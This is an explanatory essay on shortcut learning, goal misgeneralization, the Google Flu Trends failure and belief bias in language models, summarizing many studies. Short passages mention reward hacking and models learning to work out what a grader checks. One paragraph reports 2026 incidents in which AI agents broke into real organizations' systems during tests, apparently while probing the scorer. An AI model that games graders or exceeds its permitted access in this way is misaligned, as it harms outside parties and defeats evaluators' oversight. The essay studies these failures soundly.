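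1. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. Shape and position therefore both predict the label perfectly.
2. The network learns to use position, which is easier for it than shape.
3. New pictures with the same arrangement do not reveal this, because both rules give the right answer every time.
4. In pictures where position no longer goes with shape, the network does no better than guessing.

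The usual loss for classification helps to explain why learning stops at the easier feature. Take a simple network that adds up weighted features and turns the total into *p*, the probability that the picture shows a star. When it trains on a star, gradient descent changes the weight of feature *j* by

Δ*wⱼ* = step size × (1 − *p*) × *xⱼ*

where *xⱼ* is the value of the feature. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. Once position alone has raised it to 0.99, each star changes the weight on shape by only a fiftieth as much as before. The network has hardly any error left to learn from, although shape is just as good a cue.

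As in take-the-best, one cue decides and the others count for little. But take-the-best ranks cues by validity, and in these pictures shape and position both have a validity of 1. The network's design favours position because it treats every pixel separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not use this shortcut.

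Networks that recognize cows on grass can fail to recognize them on a beach. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make fairly good predictions. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and had collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age or hormone levels, without learning anything about the disease.

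Animals also learn to rely on cues that fail when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment, which they know only from a colleague's account, in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart similar colours. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour vision disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the odour.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

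Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how large the error of a yes-or-no rule can be after a shift. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as researchers collect more inputs, their result is

error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + ½*d* + λ

The quantity *d* measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains. Any two rules that the learner could have adopted disagree at some rate in each domain, and ½*d* is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates across the two domains that any one of these rules can achieve.

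Suppose that the only rules available for the stars and moons are shape and position. The two rules always agree on the training pictures but disagree on half of the pictures where position is random, so ½*d* is 0.5. Shape makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. The position rule made no errors in training, so its error in the new domain can be at most 50 percent, and it is exactly 50 percent. The bound is the same for the shape rule, even though its error is zero, so a developer can't use the bound to tell which rule the network has learned.

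Developers can estimate *d* without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The less accurate the classifier is, the smaller *d* is. They cannot estimate λ without labels. If the labels "cat" and "dog" swap meanings between domains, the inputs stay the same and *d* is zero, but a rule that labels an input correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other. Every rule's two error rates add up to 100 percent, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in practice. For example, people who receive very different email still mostly agree about what is spam.

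Concept shift is also hard to measure when the two domains have no inputs in common, as with photographs and cartoons. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions fail in this case, because they compare labels for the same input. It instead pairs inputs across the domains so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible, then compares the labels within each pair.

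### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong target

An error rate doesn't show how a system fails. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an agent that stops doing anything sensible after a distribution shift and one that keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They call the second case goal misgeneralization.

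Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

The reward was correct throughout, since it went only to agents that reached the coin. The CoinRun agent scores badly by that same reward, so its failure differs from reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means its designers did not want. Geirhos and colleagues mention, for example, a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

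To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One assumes that the agent was pursuing some reward *R*, and averages over the possible rewards:

*p*(τ ∣ agent) = Σ *p*(τ ∣ *R*) η(*R*)

where η(*R*) is the prior probability of each reward. The other averages over mechanisms that pursue nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization is a low reward together with a path that the first formula makes more probable. In a simple grid, the method gave a 99.99 percent probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 7 percent to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

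In CoinRun, the share of coins collected is weak evidence that an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent, but the standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues therefore tested what the agent was heading for by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the agent's movements fit the goal "go right", while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall". Trinh and Nguyen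 (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. "Pursuing the wrong goal" usefully summarizes what the agent does, but the network need not contain one mistaken goal.

Another of their games resembles the human taste for sugar. An agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers instead provided two keys for every chest, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues themselves compare this with evolution, noting that people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

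Sometimes it is unclear whether the agent has failed. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The line was always yellow in training, so choosing the gem is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

### Google Flu Trends and stable worlds

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on 2007–2008 data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In 2009 the system missed the swine flu outbreak. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. The service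 closed in 2015, after two more updates.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the most recent official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. These calculations used the final official figures, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

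Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons why Google's flu model failed. The model had learned from years when flu came in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. News reports may also have led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, so the same number of searches would have corresponded to fewer patients than before.

They explain the result by the "unstable-world principle", which Gigerenzer and his co-authors proposed in 2020. According to this principle, complex algorithms do well in stable situations, such as chess or face recognition, while simple heuristics tend to do well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. As evidence, they cite a finding that economists predicted government spending, which changes slowly, better than simple rules did, but predicted interest rates worse.

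The flu data are weaker support than they look. Part of the heuristic's advantage came from better information, because it used the latest official figure and Google's model did not. A regression on the same figure, re-estimated every week, did about as well as the heuristic, and slightly better on the first-published data, where its error was 0.24. Another very simple method, predicting each week's figure from the same week a year earlier, had an error of 0.73.

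The recency heuristic did well because it used recent data. *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* objects that simplicity is not the same as adaptability, and defends a role for big-data models. The heuristic also depends on stability. Its average error is the average change in the official figure from one report to the next, so it works because flu changes little in a week, however much it varies between years, and it would predict next month's flu poorly.

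### Whether broader training helps

If a complex model fails because its training was too narrow, broader training should help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The end of the level no longer predicted the reward perfectly, although the world had not become more stable.

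Pretraining on very large and varied collections of text and images could do the same for many cues at once. If the data include enough cows on beaches, grass becomes a less reliable sign of a cow. But Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that huge data sets still contain systematic biases. BERT, an early pretrained language model, often picked the correct line of argument in a test, partly by detecting words such as "not". When researchers removed such cues from the test, its accuracy dropped to chance.

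Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for the same weakness in broadly pretrained models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and searched for errors caused by a misleading feature, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene. For each suspected case, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the 15 models they then tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

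| Model | Ordinary questions | Generated images with a misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.0 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 47.0 |
| o3 | 85.5 | 50.0 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 |

These drops in accuracy exaggerate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers selected cases where models fail. They also compared these cases with different ordinary questions, rather than with the same questions minus the misleading feature. Still, o3's accuracy fell by 35 points even though it was not among the models used to select the cases, so broad pretraining had not removed its reliance on such cues.

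*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines a related problem in newer models, which sometimes reach the right answer to a science question by a shortcut. It reports that shortcuts became less common with each version from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1, while accuracy rose. Models in these two families still took shortcuts in 13 to 37 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 took more than the version before it. The paper attributes the improvement to post-training, so the result is only weak evidence about pretraining.

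Training on misleading features had a clearer effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on generated images from some of their cases and tested it on cases with features that were not in that training. Its accuracy rose from 35 to 78 percent, although the test covered only about 25 cases. The same training lowered its overall performance by 14 percent, probably because it had learned to rely less on cues that are usually right, such as an umbrella as a sign of rain.

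## How subject matter affects logical reasoning in language models

A believable conclusion can mislead a language model into judging an invalid argument valid. In ordinary writing, believability is presumably a decent cue to validity, because people who argue carefully usually start from premises they think are true. Belief-bias problems break this connection by including invalid arguments with believable conclusions and valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

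### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues tested models on simple inferences, syllogisms and Wason's selection task. Their 2022 preprint covered only models, but they added human participants for the final version, published in 2024. That version tested Chinchilla, three models from Google's PaLM 2 family, and GPT-3.5, all of which are now several generations old.

The classic problems appear widely online, so a model could have memorized the answers. The researchers therefore wrote new problems that followed the same designs. The simple inferences and syllogisms came in versions that agreed with common beliefs (ants are smaller than whales), contradicted them (whales are smaller than ants) or used invented words (kleegs are smaller than feps). The selection task used realistic, arbitrary or nonsensical rules. In the first round, 625 people from the UK each answered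 one problem of each kind.

The researchers listed the possible answers and compared the probabilities that a model gave them. For syllogisms and the selection task, they took the model's answer to be the one whose probability the question had raised most. The models did not write out any reasoning, so the results describe their immediate answers.

On the simple inferences, the models were mostly right, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy, as with people. On the syllogisms, all five models, like people, tended to accept an argument with a believable conclusion whether or not it was valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people and three of the models were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model relied more on belief, whether the conclusion was believable or not.

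In the selection task, people and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards. With six possible pairs, guessing gives the right answer 17 percent of the time. Overall, people did no better than that, but their results can't be compared with those from 1970, when participants could also choose a single card. Offering another 360 people a bonus for a correct answer made no clear difference. Only the slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than guessing, and they did so only with realistic rules.

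The models generally did better than people on this task. Realistic rules clearly helped three of them and probably helped the other two. However, the realistic and arbitrary versions may not have posed the same problem. One realistic rule was that passengers travelling outside the US *must* have shown a passport, while an arbitrary one was that cards with a plural word have a positive emotion. The passport rule, like the drinking law, is a requirement that still holds when somebody violates it, whereas a single counterexample makes the card rule false.

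Rules about obligations are not reliably easier for models. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) compared how models reason about what people must or may do with how they reason about what is certain or possible. Psychologists commonly assume that people find the first kind of reasoning easier. Which kind the models did better on depended on the task, and they showed content effects in both.

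### How closely the errors match

Two groups can have the same average accuracy and still fail on different problems, so Lampinen and colleagues also compared people and models on individual problems. The problems that people got wrong were also hard for the models, even among problems of the same type, such as valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Models were also less confident on simple inferences and syllogisms that took people longer to answer.

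These relationships are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are fairly weak. A regression statistic *t* with *d* degrees of freedom corresponds to a correlation of

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *d*)

For the syllogisms, *t* was 4.98 and *d* was 345, so *r* is about 0.26. For the simple inferences, *r* is about 0.12. If these came from ordinary regressions, human accuracy accounts for roughly 7 percent of the remaining variation in model accuracy between syllogisms, and 1 or 2 percent between simple inferences.

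On the selection task, people and models also made different mistakes. People most often chose P and Q, as in earlier studies. Models made this mistake less often but chose a not-P card more often. This difference is less certain than the overall accuracies, because some models' errors looked more like people's when the researchers used the plain probabilities of the answers.

### How models represent validity and truth

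These experiments show when models go wrong but not how. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for validity and plausibility in these activations. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. They used 1,280 syllogisms and ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights.

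They measured the content effect by how much accuracy improves when truth and validity agree:

CE = ½[(*A*₁ − *A*₂) + (*A*₄ − *A*₃)]

The table below shows the four accuracies as percentages for two models that answered immediately. The formula uses them as proportions between 0 and 1.

| | Valid, plausible (*A*₁) | Valid, implausible (*A*₂) | Invalid, plausible (*A*₃) | Invalid, implausible (*A*₄) | CE |
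|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 61 | 68 | 98 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97 | 61 | 91 | 97 | 0.21 |

A model that judged only whether the conclusion was true would answer every problem correctly in the outer columns and incorrectly in the middle two, giving a content effect of 1. The effect would be 0 if the conclusion's truth made no difference to the model's answers.

Next, the researchers took a model's average activations across the cases where it answered "valid" and subtracted its average activations across the cases where it answered "invalid". They call the resulting list of numbers, which points from "invalid" to "valid", the validity direction. They computed a plausibility direction the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements true or false.

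Subtracting the validity direction from the activations in a late layer turned nearly all "valid" answers into "invalid", and adding it did the reverse. Subtracting or adding the plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth. Adding or subtracting either direction in early layers had little effect.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models above. As a control, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for harmlessness and for whether one category includes another, and those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction changed a model's judgments of validity, and the validity direction changed its judgments of truth.

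This intervention is good evidence that the two judgments share part of a mechanism, but it is less clear which part. The directions work only in late layers, close to the output, so the models may assess logic and truth separately and combine them only when producing an answer.

Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the similarity was greater. But asking a model to reason in writing before answering reduced the effect without clearly changing the similarity, so the similarity can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that has written out the correct steps relies less on a rough impression of validity when it gives its final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues could not check this because they measured activations only just before the answer.

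### A circuit for one kind of syllogism

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced the steps inside GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model from 2019. They had it complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how much more likely it was to answer C, which is correct, than B.

They relied on a method called activation patching. They ran the model on an intact argument, then on one where a new letter replaced the second B, so that the premises no longer connected. They then repeated the damaged run with one component's activations copied from the intact run. If this brought back the preference for C, that component mattered. The most important components were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. They worked roughly as follows:

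1. Early heads copy the first premise. Since B followed "A are" there, they favour B again.
2. Other heads register that B occurs twice.
3. A further head uses this to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, and C overtakes B.

This is a way of correcting a bad first guess, and quite different from applying a rule of logic.

To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of its heads with averages, which removes the information specific to the argument. This weakened the model's preference for C. When they did the same to all the other heads instead, the model performed as well on letters as it did intact. With real words, removing the circuit lowered performance whether the premises were true or false. Keeping only the circuit preserved much of the performance for true premises, but not for false ones such as "All people are blond".

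Another test changed only the subject of the argument, which is A in the example and should not affect the choice between B and C. The average preference for C hardly changed when the terms were letters, but when they were words it fell by 0.66 on the model's internal scale, about three times the original preference. The size of the drop varied greatly between arguments. Kim and colleagues conclude that heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit.

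The experiment tested only valid arguments, so it covers only part of belief bias. A model can succeed by suppressing whichever term occurs twice, without distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones. The circuit therefore can't explain why models accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. GPT-2 Medium reached 60 percent accuracy on only four of fifteen valid forms of syllogism. The researchers found similar suppression in several other models, but believable content did not always help them. Pythia-410M correctly completed 51 percent of the arguments with false premises and only 40 percent of those with true premises.

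### Correcting the effect by steering

If directions in a model's activations influence its judgments, changing the activations, which researchers call activation steering, might remove the bias without retraining. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this on eight models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, multiplied the difference by a strength α, and added the result to the activations for each new argument.

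The table shows each model's best result with no worked examples in its prompt. The content effect here is in percentage points and also includes differences between valid and invalid arguments.

| Model and method | Accuracy before → after (%) | Content effect before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed α | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed α | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed α | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
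| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed α | 77.8 → 77.8 | 17.5 → 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, α chosen for each argument | 77.8 → 92.6 | 17.5 → 4.0 |

A fixed α failed with Llama 3.2 3B because a negative value made the model more accurate on valid arguments but less accurate on invalid ones, and a positive value did the reverse. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the sign separately for each argument. They compared the model's activations on that argument with stored activations from training arguments, and chose the sign based on whether most of the nearest matches were valid.

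This method worked very well, but finding the nearest matches nearly answers the question, because steering pushes the model towards "valid" if most of the matches are valid. The result shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model's answers did not reflect. It does not show that the model reasons better once steered. The training and test arguments also came from the same set of templates, so the matching may have relied partly on shared templates.

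Steering sometimes reduced performance on other tasks. On a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 53.6 percent for Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 percent for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used the overlap they had found to reduce the content effect. They subtracted a model's average activations when it judged truth from those when it judged validity, then added 1.5 times the difference to its activations in the layer where this worked best. The content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07 in Qwen2.5-32B, with almost no change in accuracy, and from 0.21 to 0.04 in Qwen3-14B. They also report that Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent, but the second figure may be a copying error because it is identical to the model's accuracy with written reasoning.

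### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. None of the models did this in the comparison with people. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that such reasoning greatly reduces the content effect. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the effect fell from 0.35 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-14B, which was trained to produce long reasoning, it fell from 0.21 to 0.01. The reduction was statistically clear across the ten models.

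Smaller reasoning models can still do badly. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 4B Thinking to judge syllogisms directly. It was right 84 percent of the time, with a content effect of 14.7 on a 100-point scale. Prompts can also make the content effect larger. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick had a content effect of 3.8 when given a few solved examples and 10.1 when given examples with step-by-step reasoning, even though one of the latter warned explicitly against this bias.

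None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026. The drop in Qwen3-14B's content effect suggests that leading models would show little of it on ordinary syllogisms when they reason at length. The effect could still appear with harder arguments or settings that cut the reasoning short.

### A competition in 2026

Both of the last two papers were entries in a competition at SemEval, a yearly workshop on how well computers handle meaning. In its main English task, systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, and the organizers scored them by

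score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + CE)]

with accuracy and the content effect both on a scale from 0 to 100. The system that Kartáč and colleagues entered had an accuracy of 95.3 and a content effect of 3.2, so its score was 95.3 / 2.44, or 39.1. It came 19th of 35.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score of 100 with a program that used text patterns and a language model to identify the form of each syllogism, then looked the form up in a list of the 24 classically valid ones. The lookup alone determined whether the argument was valid. Kartáč and colleagues similarly used a small model to translate each sentence into logical notation and a separate program to search for a proof.

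Replacing the proof program with the language model lowered accuracy on the validation problems from 96 to 79 percent and raised the content effect from 2.3 to 20.2. The model received formulas instead of sentences, but the formulas kept names such as "electronicdevice", so the subject matter was still visible.

Models can do fairly well without a solver. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on extra examples that used abstract placeholders instead of real things. The model reached 96.3 percent accuracy with a content effect of 2.2, for a score of 44.9. Akinfaderin and Diallo took a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, and used a solver only when the vote was three to two. In cross-validation, the solver changed 30 of 960 answers, correcting 19 and making 11 wrong. All 11 errors came from misreading the form of a valid argument. The solver correctly found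 the misread form invalid.

The scores exaggerate small differences. The test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each combination of validity and plausibility. A single mistake leaves a content effect of about 1.04, which lowers the score from 100 to 58. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that a system with no bias at all, but with an accuracy *a* in every group of *N* problems, should on average show a content effect of about

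200 √[*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)]

At 98 percent accuracy this is 2.3, which is enough to more than halve the score. According to their simulations, only four entries had a content effect larger than chance would produce in an unbiased system.

The measure also counts some errors unrelated to content. When Akinfaderin and Diallo used the solver for every argument, it was right about half the time on valid arguments and 98 percent of the time on invalid ones. Believability changed these figures by less than four percentage points. The content effect was still 26.3, because the competition's formula also includes the gap between valid and invalid arguments. Part of the small reasoning model's score of 14.7 may have the same cause, so that score isn't directly comparable with the figures from Bertolazzi and colleagues.

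### A useful prior, copied answers or the wrong task

A content effect could come from a prior that usually helps. Suppose that 80 percent of the arguments with believable conclusions in a model's training text are valid, giving odds of 4 to 1. On a hard, invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion, the model's processing of the logic might give only weak evidence against validity, say 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 2 to 1 in favour, so "valid" is the more likely answer in ordinary text but is wrong here. On an easy problem, the evidence might be 50 to 1 against validity, and the prior would not change the answer.

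This account explains why content mattered for syllogisms but not for simple inferences, and why written reasoning usually reduces the effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues similarly suggest that models rarely encounter valid arguments with false premises in training, but they have not measured how rare such arguments are.

Alternatively, models may copy people's mistakes. Training text contains bad arguments that people accepted because they liked the conclusion, and pretraining trains models to predict what people write. Copying explains the contrast between easy and hard problems just as well, since people show it too. It fits less well with the selection task, where models made the typical human error of choosing P and Q less often than people did. The weak correlations between people and models across problems don't favour either account, because the same wording could be difficult for both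 for independent reasons.

An experiment on training data could separate these explanations. Researchers could train one model on text in which every judgment of validity is correct and valid arguments usually have true conclusions. If this model showed a content effect, the effect could not come from copying human bias. They could train another model on text where truth and validity are unrelated but some judgments of validity contain human belief bias, which would rule out a useful prior as the source of any content effect. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind because their own results cannot show which features of the training data matter.

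Models might also take "valid" in its everyday sense of reasonable or true. This can't fully explain the results for Qwen2.5-32B, which was right on 61 and 68 percent of the problems where truth and validity conflicted. If it had judged only truth, it would have got all of them wrong. But it might sometimes judge truth and sometimes validity. Researchers could test this by avoiding the word "valid" and asking whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion was false. If the content effect disappeared with that wording while models still had to answer immediately, the cause would be how they interpreted the question.

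## What counts as the ancestral environment of a language model

A language model may judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable because, in its training text, believable conclusions usually came with valid arguments. This habit, called belief bias, would then be a candidate for mismatch, and the training text would be the environment it fits. But developers also train models on people's preferences and on graded tasks, and a habit could come from any of these. The ancestral environment of a human trait is the set of past conditions, weighted by how strongly each selected for the trait. A model's training conditions are on record, at least inside the company that trained it, but it is still unclear how to weight them.

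### Four candidates

The obvious candidate is the training text. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, an essay that treats training as very fast evolution, places language models in "environments of pure text". The text determines which words, tasks and opinions are common, but the reward comes from the task of predicting the next word.

The prediction task also limits what a model has to learn from the text. According to *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), training forces an ideal predictor to preserve some distinctions between states of the world but lets it merge others. For example, if people wrote exactly the same sentences about two species of beetle, a model could treat them as one species without increasing its loss.

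| Candidate | What it rewards | Habit it would leave | When the habit does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | Nothing by itself, but it sets what is common | Doing best with familiar tasks and repeating common opinions | The task is rare or the common opinion is wrong |
| Predicting the text | A high probability for the word that comes next | Leaning towards likely sentences | The right answer is an unlikely sentence |
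| Raters | Answers that people prefer | Agreeing with users and sounding helpful | The user is mistaken |
| Graded tasks | Outputs that score well | Working out what the grader checks, or guessing when a blank scores nothing | The grader's check differs from what the user wants |

Karpathy's *The space of minds* lists similar pressures on language models. He thinks most of the training signal comes from imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning adds an urge to guess what the task is in order to collect its rewards. Outside training, he adds, companies compare versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep those that bring people back, which favours flattery. This process resembles natural selection more closely than training does, because it picks among finished variants.

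Two incidents from 2026 seem to fit the habit in the last row of the table. During a test of their hacking skills, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

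Training on graded tasks could well produce an interest in scorers, but this is an inference, because the incidents don't show which stage of training led the models to act as they did during a test. If testers set up a test wrongly, a model that acts on a real system may also just be doing the task they gave it.

### The cipher test

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-developed argument from the training task. Autoregression here means predicting the next word. The paper proposes understanding a system through the problem it developed to solve, as biologists explain the good spatial memory of birds that hide seeds. A language model's problem consists of the task, the examples it trains on, and the network's architecture.

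They compare each part to a source of human problems. A taste for fatty food does harm because the environment changed. Back pain is common partly because the task changed, from walking on four legs to walking on two. The eye's blind spot comes from its architecture.

From the task and the examples, they predict that a model will lean towards likely sentences even when probability should be irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximizes

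P(input | output) × P(output)

When a network decodes a cipher, the first factor alone should determine the answer, because only one sentence could have produced the coded text. But the network's estimate of that factor is imperfect, so the second factor can influence the answer too. Suppose the network's processing of the letters favours the correct sentence over a more ordinary one by 100 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in text. The network then favours the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates these two factors, only that it should behave as if it did.

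They tested this with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" They took 100 sentences from a news service as likely answers. They made less likely answers by replacing some words with words of the same length that were improbable in context, then made the least likely set by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences correctly but only 13 percent of the least likely. When it had to reverse the order of words in a list, its accuracy was 97 percent if the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it was unlikely.

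Task frequency also mattered. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common on the internet as a cipher that moves letters two places, and GPT-4 was much better at decoding it, although the two are equally complicated. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

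These results are good evidence that pretraining gives models habits that appear in quite different tasks. They do not show how much the later stages matter, because McCoy and colleagues left instruction training out of their analysis. The researchers conjectured that pretraining has more influence because it takes much longer.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, a model OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

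Task frequency had less effect on o1. It scored about equally on the common and rare versions until the researchers made the problems harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with *i*. It then did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. Forming acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first lowered its accuracy only from 100 to 99.9 percent but took far more reasoning. A newer model might make no mistakes on any of these tasks and still take longer on the rare ones, so measuring accuracy alone could miss the effect.

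McCoy and colleagues conclude that explaining a system means considering every kind of optimization that shaped it. This is a significant change from the 2023 analysis, which considered only next-word prediction. It remains unclear how much of a system's behavior to attribute to each stage of training.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

One way to find the source of a model's habit is to change one stage of training and keep the others the same. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further, on its own instruction data and on the other's, an exchange they call cross-tuning. They ran every combination three times with different random settings, because chance in training also affects biases.

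They measured 32 biases, mostly by asking two versions of a question. In the neutral version of the anchoring test, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate. In the other version, they first asked whether the share should be more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the model's answers moved in the direction expected of people.

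Each model then had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers measured how far apart these lists were. If a bias comes from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If it comes from pretraining, models with the same pretrained base should have similar scores.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Difference |
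|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 12% |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

Grouping the models by pretrained model works better than grouping them by instruction data, and the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The distances between models support only the narrower claim that the choice of pretrained model matters more than the choice between these two sets of instruction data. Two models with the same base were still nearly as far apart as two with different bases.

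The scores before fine-tuning also complicate the conclusion. On a measure of belief bias for invalid arguments, OLMo scored 0.00 before its original fine-tuning and 0.53 after it, and T5 rose from 0.03 to 0.39. On the measure for valid arguments, both started near zero, but OLMo fell to −0.32 while T5 rose to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. This is plausible, but a pretrained model may also score near zero because it does not yet answer questions properly.

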